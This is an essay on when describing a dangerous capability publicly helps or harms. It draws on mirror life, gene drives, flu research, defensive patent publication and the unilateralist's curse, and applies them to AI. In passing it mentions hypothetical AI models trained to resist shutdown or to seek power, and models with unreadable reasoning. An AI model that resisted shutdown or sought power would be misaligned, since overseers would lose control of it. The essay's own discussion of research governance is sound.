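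A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version of METR's report on Anthropic. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White described the missing information as "highly commercially sensitive" and likely to help other developers, and accepted that its absence makes METR's work hard to check.

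Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could gain from evidence about its research even without a complete method, and this belief is informative because the company knows what the evidence contains. But it would have a commercial reason to redact the same material even if faster progress elsewhere weren't dangerous. The company may also be worried about safety, since its chief executive has called for AI companies to slow down. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

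Other companies' decisions are just as hard to interpret. Nvidia released its code for training large language models but not the model it had trained. The code encouraged people to buy Nvidia's chips, while a free model would have let some of those customers avoid training their own. DeepMind's researchers said the company was also reluctant to publish papers that made Google's Gemini models look bad. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that an idea is dangerous, and a company may publish a dangerous idea because doing so is good for business.

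Sharing the evidence privately would keep most of it from rivals. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied to Anthropic on 4 December and asked for a confidential copy within a week. He wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. A confidential copy could speed up other developers only if it leaked, so Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse again, such as a fear of leaks.

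## Has describing a danger early ever slowed it or changed its course?

AI companies withhold ideas so that rivals can't build on them, but some biologists have published a long account of something dangerous, hoping that nobody would make it.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each of these molecules. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) says scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years.

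Until recently, the idea of mirror life excited biologists. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Mirror bacteria were a favourite, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). They might reveal something about the origin of life and might produce drugs that didn't provoke the immune system. That year the NSF awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells, worth nearly $4 million in total according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

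Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, and *Wired* raised the danger again in 2010, but neither warning stopped anyone. Mirror organisms seemed too far off to worry about, and the 2019 meeting included no immunologists, who might have taken the danger seriously.

The warning that did have an effect came from several years of private work. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, began paying for research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, on biological risks that included mirror life. Esvelt grew alarmed, and in February 2022 he described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman put the argument to leading ecologists and immunologists, none of whom could refute it.

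By early 2024 a larger group, including Kate Adamala, who had shared in the 2019 NSF funding, was trying to disprove the danger. The group feared that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which might then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. Vaughn Cooper, one of the biologists, told The New York Times (2024) that they had all done their best to "shoot it down" and had failed.

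These conversations led Adamala and her colleagues to give up their work on mirror cells before the public had heard of the danger. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* also names Michael Kay, a biochemist who once hoped to help create mirror life but changed his mind.

### The decision to publish

In the second half of 2024, members of the group briefed the White House, the NSF, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments, among others. On 12 December, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They asked governments and institutions not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders to say they wouldn't pay for it. They did not ask for new limits on most research into individual mirror molecules.

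The *Technical report on mirror bacteria* (2024) explains why it was published. It accepts that publication would draw attention to something destructive, and says this isn't always the best way to deal with a threat. It gives two reasons for publishing anyway. First, if nobody objected, well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually, and might then make them hardier for convenience. Second, a malicious group could do very little with the report. Creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget, so such a group would need respectable scientists to do most of the work first.

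The earlier model of independent discovery can express this argument, with $\lambda$ now standing for each group's yearly chance of building the technology. A warning slows the technology if the groups it stops had a higher combined rate than the groups it inspires:

$$\sum \lambda_{\text{stopped}} > \sum \lambda_{\text{started}}$$

Suppose four groups each have a 2% chance per year of making mirror life, so the average wait until one succeeds is 12.5 years. A warning persuades three of them to stop but inspires a reckless newcomer with a 0.5% chance. The combined rate falls from 8% to 2.5%, and the average wait rises to 40 years. If the warning had persuaded only one group to stop and inspired two newcomers as capable as the original groups, the rate would have risen to 10% and the wait would have fallen to ten years. The real chance of making mirror life is close to zero today and would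 rise as the science advances, but the comparison works the same way.

### What the warning achieved

After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks weren't severe. Two of the 38 scientists wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped.

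Official bodies have moved more slowly. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that several American funders have refused to support work towards mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, but as of February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. In March the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) used mirror life as an example of a technology that governments may need to discuss before it exists.

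*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) urges the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. The paper also calls for U.S. cooperation with China and rejects secrecy as impractical and likely to create mistrust.

Some scientists think the alarm is exaggerated. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of dangers to humanity. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, considers mirror organisms far beyond present science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research that could lead to new medicines. Zhu wants to develop one component of a mirror cell for making drugs, but Adamala would forbid it. If Zhu is right, the warning could delay useful medicine in order to prevent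 a distant danger.

Publication has at least let outsiders check the argument. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, ran computer simulations that suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. It now wants laboratories to test whether immune systems would fail to detect the bacteria, using experiments that wouldn't help anyone create mirror life.

It is harder to say how much the warning has delayed mirror life. Creating it might take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost about $3 billion. The two NSF grants came to roughly a tenth of one per cent of that, so the projects that stopped were a long way from success. The private conversations also contributed, since Adamala's group stopped before the warning was published. But the organisers couldn't have spoken privately to every laboratory and funder in the world, and anyone who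 now proposes a project on that scale will have to answer the warning. If mirror life requires a project that large, the delay could eventually be long.

### Gene drives

Esvelt had been through a similar decision a decade earlier. An animal normally passes a given version of a gene to about half of its offspring. A *gene drive* makes nearly all the offspring inherit that version, so a change made in a few animals can spread through a wild population. In 2003 Austin Burt of Imperial College London had proposed a way to engineer a gene drive, but it was difficult. In 2013 Esvelt, then at Harvard, realised that the new gene-editing tool CRISPR would make it much easier. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, or might damage an ecosystem if it escaped.

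In July 2014 Esvelt and three colleagues published the idea before anyone had shown it worked in an animal. They also proposed safeguards, including a second drive that could overwrite the first. A companion article in *Science* called for public discussion and for tests of these safeguards before any release.

Eight months later, Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier at the University of California, San Diego, reported a CRISPR gene drive in fruit flies. Their work had not started from Esvelt's paper, so if Esvelt had kept quiet, the first drive in an animal would probably have arrived at about the same time, but before anyone had suggested how to contain it.

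The warning changed what happened next. In 2015 Gantz and Bier joined Esvelt, Burt and other researchers in recommending that laboratories use more than one kind of containment for such experiments. In 2016 the National Academies concluded that nobody yet knew enough to release a gene drive into the wild, but supported further laboratory work and carefully controlled field trials. The next year the American military's research agency announced $65 million for research on controlling and reversing gene editing, including gene drives. Esvelt's laboratory has since worked on drives that would spread only locally.

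Gene drive research did not slow down. Laboratories soon built gene drives in mosquitoes, and in 2016 the member countries of the UN's biodiversity convention rejected calls for a moratorium. But nobody released a gene drive in the wild in the ten years after Esvelt's paper. The warning may have contributed to that delay, although technical problems and the need for local consent would have caused much of it anyway.

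Esvelt came to regret the 2014 paper's suggestion of using gene drives against invasive species. Later modelling indicated that an ordinary drive could spread far beyond the place where conservationists released it. He has still defended publishing the method, because a gene drive is slow, easy to detect and possible to counter. A perfect drive's share of the population roughly doubles each generation while it is rare, so it would take about 12 generations to go from one in a thousand individuals to nearly all of them. That is about a year for an insect that breeds monthly, and much longer for most mammals.

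Esvelt published his own discovery, but he is more cautious about information on dangerous viruses. In a 2018 MIT News interview, *Taming "information hazards" in synthetic biology research*, he said that instructions for doing harm were freely available online and that openness had drawbacks. He thinks critics of hazardous work add to the problem by explaining the danger to journalists. Each person assumes one more mention can't matter, but the mentions build up "until it's on Wikipedia". He advises others to be more careful about even citing some kinds of work. His positions on the two cases are consistent if what matters is whether defenders can act faster than attackers.

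### Work done first, argued about later

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference that his laboratory had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

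Both groups had already sent papers to journals. In December, the US government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting about a year. But in March, after reviewing revised versions, the advisers supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. One difficulty with withholding the details was that nobody had a practical way to send them only to people who needed them. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

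The dispute did lead to more oversight. In 2014, more than two years after the results that started it became public, the United States stopped funding some experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. In 2017 it allowed the funding again under a stricter review.

In 2016 a Canadian laboratory reconstructed horsepox, a possibly extinct virus that is harmless to people, for around $100,000. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Supporters hoped the virus would lead to a better vaccine, while critics feared that the published methods would help someone start a pandemic. Their objections came too late to prevent the experiment and did not stop publication.

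Esvelt told MIT News that reviewers should have seen the plan before the work began. They might have suggested demonstrating the technique on a virus with no harmful relatives, or developing the vaccine without saying how the laboratory had obtained the virus. Once the work was finished, it was too late for the first suggestion, and the second needed the agreement of researchers who had a result to publish.

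These cases suggest that an objection works best before anyone has invested much in the work. The mirror-life group asked scientists to give up a project that had barely begun. The critics of the H5N1 work asked scientists to hide a discovery. Leo Szilard made a similar request of nuclear physicists in 1939, with little success. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Esvelt warned about gene drives early and other laboratories went ahead.

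### How few groups could do it

The mirror-life group could invite many of the people most likely to build a mirror cell to the same discussion. Similarly, the H5N1 pause was possible because few laboratories did that research. But any well-equipped genetics laboratory could attempt a gene drive once CRISPR was available.

Some speculative AI capabilities would require training a new leading model, which only a few dozen organisations can do. A warning could reach all of them, though more would join them as costs fell. Other capabilities might only require connecting existing models to other software. Anyone with an ordinary computer might do that, so a meeting could not include everyone able to develop them.

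Biologists also hope to keep mirror life difficult to create by not making certain components. Few AI capabilities depend on components that could be left unmade, because a dangerous system would need the same chips and general-purpose models that companies already make for other uses.

### Whether funders could refuse

Researchers who wanted to build mirror bacteria depended on funding from governments and foundations, which could refuse without losing anything. The same is true of some university AI research. A warning might well persuade a grant committee to reject a proposal to train a model that resists being shut down.

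Customers and investors fund the leading AI companies' research. An investor who objects can sell their shares to someone who doesn't. A company's managers could decide not to build something, but they would give up their own profits, and no outside funder could make the decision for them. Governments could ban the work, but that would probably require several countries to agree, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board sees a real risk that advanced AI will lead to an arms race.

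### Money and alternatives

The scientists who gave up mirror life lost relatively little. Adamala and colleagues judged that its foreseeable benefits were limited, since chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without mirror bacteria. The scientists could continue most of their research, and nobody had a product to cancel. In the H5N1 and horsepox cases, supporters argued that the work would help prepare for pandemics or make vaccines. They and their critics disagreed about whether safer experiments would do as well.

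Many speculative AI capabilities would be very valuable. An agent that could run a business for a month without supervision might be dangerous for the same reasons it would be profitable, so a warning about it would also draw attention to its commercial value. This corresponds to the version of the four-group example in which one group stops and two capable newcomers start.

Sometimes a safer alternative exists but costs more. Suppose somebody suggests a change that would make models cheaper to run but make their reasoning impossible for people to read. Companies could keep using readable models, though each would worry that its rivals had switched. A warning might be enough to stop them from switching if the saving were 2%, but if it were 80%, they would probably switch unless a law prevented it.

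The closest AI equivalent of mirror life would be an expensive project with little commercial use, such as training a very large model to seek power just to see what it would do. Only a handful of companies could afford this, and researchers could learn many of the same things from small models. A public warning could plausibly stop such a project, especially if it came before anyone had spent money on it.

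### Who gains from being first

A country that believed the warning would gain little from building mirror life, because the bacteria would threaten its own people and crops as much as anyone else's. Kalra and colleagues can therefore reasonably recommend restraint even if another country is cheating. They still worry about people who don't believe the danger is real, or who think they could control the organism or use it as a weapon.

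Warnings about AI often leave more room for readers to hope that a careful developer could build the technology safely. Nobody has argued that the world needs a careful developer of mirror bacteria, but Sam Altman feared superhuman AI and still helped to found OpenAI. An author who wants to prevent an AI capability therefore has to persuade readers that it would be dangerous even if they built it themselves.

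Even if no warning could stop people from developing a capability, describing it might still influence how they build it, as Esvelt's description of gene drives did. Gantz and Bier had good reasons to adopt the proposed containment measures, which were easy to adopt and let them continue their research. AI developers might similarly accept an easy safeguard published alongside a description of a new kind of agent. The comparison is weakest on speed, because a gene drive needs many generations to spread, whereas somebody can copy a program around the world in minutes. The safeguard would therefore have to be ready before the agent was.

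## Does publishing first keep others from controlling a technology?

Some people publish an idea because they fear that one company will own it. A *defensive publication* publicly describes an invention in order to stop anyone from patenting it. People who worry about one company controlling a powerful AI capability might consider writing one.

Defensive publication works because a patent can cover only what is new. Suppose an engineer publishes a full design for a software agent in March, and a company applies to patent the same design in June. The examiner finds the published design and rejects the company's claim. Anyone may then build the agent without paying, unless an older patent covers part of it.

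A publication can also block patents on slightly more advanced inventions, because a patentable invention must not be obvious to a skilled person who knows the prior art. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, imagines a company whose new computer chip is 10% faster than any other. A rival publishes a design for a chip that is 5% faster. The rival's design isn't good enough to patent, but it may make the company's chip seem too small an improvement to patent either.

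### What counts as published

A document shows that an invention is not new only if it alone describes every part of the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to make it. Parchomovsky notes that a merely suggestive account is not enough. In practice the standard can be lower. According to the USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), American examiners presume that a document describing the whole invention is enabling, and the applicant has to prove otherwise. Examiners can also combine several documents to show that an invention is obvious, and for that purpose they can use whatever a document teaches, even if the device it describes doesn't work.

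The account doesn't need peer review or a well-known publisher. From 1958 to 1998, IBM printed its own journal for this purpose, the *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*. Google posts its defensive publications on the Technical Disclosure Commons, a free online archive open to other inventors. In American courts, a document counts if interested people could have found it, even without proof that anyone read it. In one case, a doctoral dissertation in a German library counted because the library had indexed it. In another, a thesis that appeared in a catalogue but not in an index did not count.

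Publishing can also prevent inventors from patenting their own work. The United States, Canada and Japan let inventors apply up to 12 months after they publish. The European Patent Office has almost no grace period, so an inventor who publishes first usually can't get a European patent. In the United States, an inventor might still apply during the year after publishing, so others can't be sure the idea is free to use until that year has passed.

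### Why a company would give an idea away

Parchomovsky explains the strategy with a game. Two companies each pay $1 to roll a die that is equally likely to show a one or a four, and each may then pay another $1 to roll again. Points represent progress beyond the prior art. A patent requires six points, so a company needs two fours. The patent earns its owner $20 and leaves the other company with nothing. But if the other company has five points, it can publish what it knows. The leader, with eight points, is then only three points ahead of the prior art, so neither company gets a patent and each earns $8.

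Suppose company A rolls a four and company B rolls a one. B can no longer win, and if it couldn't publish, it would quit. But there is a one-in-four chance that A rolls another four and B rolls its first, which would let B block the patent. B's expected profit from a second roll is therefore

$$\frac{1}{4} \times 8 - 1 = 1 \text{ dollar}$$

A's expected profit from its second roll falls from $9 to $6. A is just as likely as before to finish the invention, but it may have to share the market. If A had expected this from the start, it might have invested less.

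Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, doubted that trailing companies such as B would often publish. American law then favoured the first inventor, so publishing after the leader had made the invention did not harm the leader's claim to a patent unless the leader waited more than a year to apply. They thought the remaining opportunities to publish would mostly arise while the trailing company could still win, so publishing might spoil its own chance of a patent. They also thought a trailing company might threaten to publish, then agree not to in exchange for a cheap licence. Parchomovsky expected leaders to refuse such deals, because making a deal with one rival would invite threats from others.

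Parchomovsky predicted that switching to a first-to-file rule, as the United States did in March 2013, would help companies that publish defensively, because a rival's publication could block the leading company's patent until that company applied for it. Valentine, Zhang and Zheng (2024) tested this prediction in *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* by comparing fields where a company lagged behind its competitors with fields where it didn't. IBM, for example, lagged in aircraft, which made up 0.004% of its patents.

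After the change, companies published 2.5% more scientific papers in the fields where they lagged, relative to their other fields. The patent office also rejected more of their competitors' applications in those fields as old or obvious. So the strategy seems to be real, but the effect is small. Companies also filed fewer patents where they lagged, so some of the papers may have described work they would otherwise have disclosed in a patent.

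Lichtman and colleagues thought that leaders had a better reason to disclose. A leader that publishes some of its results makes the eventual patent less valuable and shows its rivals how far behind they are, which may persuade them to quit. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models a similar tactic, in which the leader announces that it has applied for a patent.

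### A longer race for the patent

*Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) models a patent race in which companies publish when they are behind and a rival is close to winning. Publication raises the standard for a patent, which sets both companies back and gives the trailing one time to catch up, so the race lasts longer. A company may therefore publish even if it still wants the patent.

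A leader that discloses its findings to drive out rivals may end the competition sooner, but the invention could take longer because fewer groups would be working on it. However, any rivals that remain might progress faster, since they can use what the leader disclosed.

In these models, the race ends when somebody earns a patent, and publishing delays that by raising the standard. Bar's result therefore doesn't show that publishing slows the technology itself. Suppose, in the die game, that a working device takes eight points. If B publishes its five points, a patent now takes 11, but anyone who reads B's account needs only three more to build the device.

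Ponce (2007), in *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, separates two effects of disclosure: it makes a rival less likely to get a patent, but it also makes the rival's research cheaper. A criminal group or a foreign army may not care about the patent but would still benefit from the cheaper research.

Publishing can also attract people who want to improve on an idea. Bar-Gill and Parchomovsky (2003) argue in *The Value of Giving Away Secrets* that a broad patent discourages them, because its owner could demand high fees once they had done the work. An inventor who patents less and publishes the rest gives up some of that power, which encourages follow-on inventions. The inventor can still earn fees from the narrower patent. For a dangerous capability, faster improvement would be a reason not to publish.

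### Publishing a dangerous capability

A defensive publication stops a company from patenting an idea, but it doesn't stop anyone from using it. If a company would otherwise have patented a dangerous capability and refused to license it, publishing removes a legal obstacle that could have lasted 20 years. Somebody who fears that one company will control the capability may think this worthwhile, but publishing also makes the capability available to more people, which is worse for somebody who fears the capability itself.

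Publishing first may not do much to keep others from controlling an AI technology. The leading companies rely heavily on secrecy, computing power and private trained models. If an engineer published a design for an agent that negotiates house sales, no company could patent that design, but a large company could still build the best version, keep the model private and patent its own improvements.

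A bigger problem is that, to be confident of defeating a patent, the author has to explain the hard steps well enough for a skilled reader to follow them, and a builder needs the same explanation. A publication that leaves out a hard step might still defeat the patent if an examiner could find that step in another document, but then a builder could find it there too. A vague sketch reveals less, but it might draw attention to the idea without blocking the patent.

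An author could try to avoid this by publishing a full account somewhere obscure. The law requires only that interested people could find it, and the studies of patent libraries suggest that inventors make less use of public documents that are inconvenient to reach. But the patent examiner might also miss the account. The office would then grant the patent, and somebody would have to challenge it.

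It is also becoming harder to rely on a publication staying obscure. Law360's *Submitting Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights* reports that the US patent office ran a trial from October 2025 to April 2026 in which an AI tool found the ten most relevant earlier documents for each application. A builder could use similar tools to find obscure publications.

### Descriptions written by AI

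AI can write defensive publications far faster than people can. A company could have its agents describe and post millions of variations on an idea to try to block rivals' patents across a whole field.

It is unclear how far this would work. In its 2024 notice, the USPTO said that a document is currently presumed to be enabling regardless of "who or what" wrote it. It asked the public whether that should change for text that no person has checked, which might contain invented facts. It also asked whether there could eventually be so much of this text that a skilled person searching carefully would miss the relevant documents, which would make it harder to call them publicly accessible.

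The notice did not change any rules. In November 2025 the office published *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, which treats AI as a tool and presumes that the named inventors are human. It covers who can be an inventor, so the questions about prior art remain open. For now, an AI-written account that people can find should count as prior art like any other, though an applicant can argue that it wouldn't enable anyone to make the invention.

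Publishing many descriptions of a dangerous capability would be risky even if most of them were wrong. If experiments were cheap, someone trying to build the capability could have AI agents test every description.

People may also publish an invention by accident. DLA Piper's *Before you prompt* (2026) warns that describing an invention to an AI tool could count as disclosing it. Law360's article argues that this could happen if the model retains the idea and might repeat it to other users. That would be hard to prove, because someone would have to show that a stranger could have got the idea from the model before the inventor applied for a patent.

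### A patent as a brake

An inventor can also try the opposite, patenting a dangerous technology to restrict it. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, the gene-editing tool that made gene drives practical. In September 2016 it announced it had licensed them to the seed company Monsanto with several conditions.

The Broad's agricultural licences bar companies from using CRISPR for gene drives or to make plants produce sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year (Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*). Companies also may not use it to modify tobacco, except for basic research or to manufacture other products. The Broad kept these restrictions when it began offering joint licences with another seed company, Pioneer (Broad Institute, *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*). An earlier licence,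 to the medical company Editas, ruled out editing human embryos.

Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*, recommend ethical restrictions in patent licences to restrain a technology while governments decide what to do. A patent owner can act without waiting for broad agreement and can enforce the restrictions in court. They expire with the patent, by which time lawmakers may have caught up. But the restrictions also make a licence less valuable, so an owner who needs the money may leave them out. A rival may also challenge the patents, as the University of California did with the Broad Institute's.

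The gene-drive ban probably had little effect on gene-drive research, because university laboratories did the early work and the Broad makes its tools freely available to academic and non-profit researchers. Kevin Esvelt, who had warned about gene drives, planned to enforce his own patents against academics who used the technology without disclosing their plans and the safety issues they raised.

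A licence binds only the people who sign it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The Editas licence would have forbidden the editing, but he had not signed it. A Chinese court later jailed him under criminal law.

Patents do little to stop governments from using an invention. A patent applies only in countries where the inventor obtained one. Even in the United States, the government can use an invention patented there without permission, as long as it pays compensation. The threat of a patent lawsuit is also unlikely to deter criminals planning an attack.

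A company that relies on secrecy could infringe a patent without anyone noticing. The owner of a patent on an AI training method would struggle to prove that a company had used it inside its own data centre. A patent on a product, such as an agent that negotiates house sales, would be easier to enforce because the owner could buy the product and examine it. But few independent AI researchers could afford to obtain a patent and enforce it in court. Valentine and colleagues cite estimates of more than $50,000 to obtain an average American patent, and $700,000 for a trial even when less than $1 million is at stake.

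A patent on a dangerous capability would also let people it couldn't restrain read how to build the capability. The patent office usually publishes the application months before it grants the patent, and the owner can't sue before the grant.

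## When do the arguments for withholding a description hold?

An inventor who patents a dangerous capability has to publish how it works. An author who finds that unacceptable can keep quiet, leave out part of the idea, or tell only a few people.

### Readers who would never have thought of it

Experts often defend publishing an idea by saying that it is obvious. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, whether that is a good defence depends on who might misuse the idea. If the likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, such as hostile governments, they probably know an obvious idea already or soon will, so publishing it mainly helps everybody else. But if they are many unsophisticated people, a lot of them may never think of even an easy idea on their own, and publishing it could help them.

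In the rate model of independent discovery, having many potential misusers doesn't necessarily make up for their lack of skill. Suppose a thousand people would misuse an idea, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of thinking of it. It would take ten years on average for the first of them to think of it, even if an expert could do so in an afternoon.

Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous one to publish. Their argument for withholding a description is therefore strongest when the idea is harder to come up with than to carry out. But people who can't think of an idea usually can't carry it out either, and a speculative description usually leaves the hardest piece missing. AI agents may make it more common for the idea to be the harder part, by building things for people who lack the skill. But the same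 agents might also suggest the idea to anyone who asked, and then withholding it would achieve less.

Lewis and colleagues also think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. If people applied this rule to every vague worry, almost everyone who writes about risk would have to stop. They add that information about how serious a hazard is can be very valuable, and people often get it by discussing the hazard.

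### When one optimist is enough

Suppose ten people have independently had the same dangerous idea. Each writes it up and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the text safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when any member of a group can act alone and the action affects everybody. Even if every member is careful and wants the best for the world, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group.

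One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen not to say. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy kept nuclear policy from proper public scrutiny.

The 65% figure depends on people making their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same misleading article, they might all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that anyone published would then be only 10%.

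People can counter the curse by setting a higher bar for acting on an idea. In the ten-person example, each person would have to cut their chance of error to about 1% to bring the group's chance back down to 10%. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how good a project should look before anyone goes ahead, assuming that good and bad projects are equally common and that people's errors are typically as large as the projects' true values. A person deciding alone should go ahead with any project that looks better than doing nothing. If four people could each go ahead, they should do so only when the project looks good enough to rank in about the best sixth of projects by true value.

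A vote would help even more. At least six of the ten would have to make the same mistake, which has a chance of about one in 7,000 if they judge independently. Letting one person decide would also remove the curse, even if that person were chosen arbitrarily, such as for being the tallest, because only one person's errors would matter. But to vote on a secret idea, people have to find each other and discuss it, which may spread the idea further. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that an author who can't consult the others should imagine how they would vote.

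The curse also works in reverse when anyone can block an action. If ten reviewers each independently have a 10% chance of judging a safe text dangerous, and any of them can veto it, they will block about 65% of safe texts. A cautious community that gives every member a veto could easily suppress most of what it ought to publish.

Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that many people in history who acted against the majority's wishes turned out to be right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most others with access to them presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds more examples, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people who favour inaction should point to specific harms instead of a general rule. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember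 the successes better than the failures. They also suspect that scientists used to be too deferential and no longer are, so the curse may do more damage now.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, takes a position between these two. He accepts the argument but thinks society already catches many individual mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later tests are designed to find them. The curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong thought future AI would fall into all three groups.

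For speculative ideas, the curse also depends on how many people already have the idea. An obvious idea may have occurred to many people, so one of them will probably publish it, but each publication saves builders little time. The curse doesn't apply when only one person has thought of an idea, as may happen with a very unusual one, though publishing it could still do harm. The curse matters most when a small group, such as colleagues at one laboratory or members of a private forum, knows something that outsiders would take years to find. Such people can also consult each other most easily.

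### Do safety researchers help the wrong people?

Some AI safety researchers argue that nearly all ideas about AI should stay among trusted colleagues. They point out that far more people are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, and that the first group has much more money. Almost any insight into how AI works is useful to both groups. A warning doesn't avoid the problem, because calling an idea dangerous also tells people it is powerful.

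On this view, the outcome depends on whether safety researchers or the builders of dangerous AI finish first. Suppose safety researchers need ten more years and the builders need nine, so the safety work would be finished 12 months too late. An idea that saves safety researchers six months and the builders three would cut the gap to nine months, so it would be worth publishing even though it speeds up dangerous AI. An idea that saves safety researchers three months and the builders six would widen the gap to 15 months.

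Training from human feedback gives this argument some support, since it was developed partly for safety and later helped make ChatGPT a success. But its developers had published a working method with results, not just a description. Other safety researchers reply that it is very hard to have an idea that helps the leading companies, because those companies have more ideas than they can test and mainly lack knowledge of which ones work. They are also ahead of the published research, so an idea that looks new to an outsider may be old to them.

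The argument for keeping ideas private is much stronger for tested methods than for speculation. Few safety researchers could make progress without discussing how AI systems work. If a policy deprived them of a year of useful criticism to keep a few untested ideas from companies, safety research would probably fall further behind AI capabilities.

### What secrecy can cost

In 2013, American researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, a poison that had long been on government lists of dangerous agents. They believed existing antitoxins did not work against it, so they got permission to publish without the genetic sequence, which could have helped someone acquire the toxin.

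Withholding the sequence also limited how many laboratories could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues think too much caution got in the way of assessing the risk in this case. The researchers had overestimated the hazard, and their secrecy made the error harder to find. A person who privately worries about an AI capability could easily make the same mistake, since most speculative ideas don't work and the person who has the idea may be slower than others to notice.

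Publication can also prevent accidents. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mice published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that had killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared the paper would help someone overcome the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government considered publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a more dangerous virus without realising the risk. The paper also prompted research on smallpox drugs. Even so, Lewis and colleagues think this case needed a stronger justification than the toxin did, because the worst outcome was a pandemic.

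Governments also find it hard to act on a danger that nobody will describe. Funders refused to pay for mirror bacteria after scientists had told them what the bacteria were and why they might spread. They could not have done so if scientists had warned only that "some future biology" could be dangerous. Policymakers usually need to know what a capability could do, who could build it and how soon, but they rarely need to know how to solve the hardest technical step. The few officials who do can ask for a private briefing.

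### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison of attackers and defenders offers a way to weigh these arguments against each other:

| Factor | Favours withholding | Favours publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Possession without publication | Attackers would not find the knowledge or get it from each other | Attackers already have it and defenders don't |
| Ability to use it | Attackers can understand it and have whatever else they need | Attackers lack skill, money or equipment |
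| Transfer between attack and defence | A defensive design shows attackers how to evade it | Knowledge of an attack shows defenders what to fix |
| People working on defence | Nobody new would start | Many people would start |
| Availability of a fix | No good defence exists | A small change removes the weakness |
| Spreading the fix | Millions of people must change their habits | One organisation can make the change for everybody |

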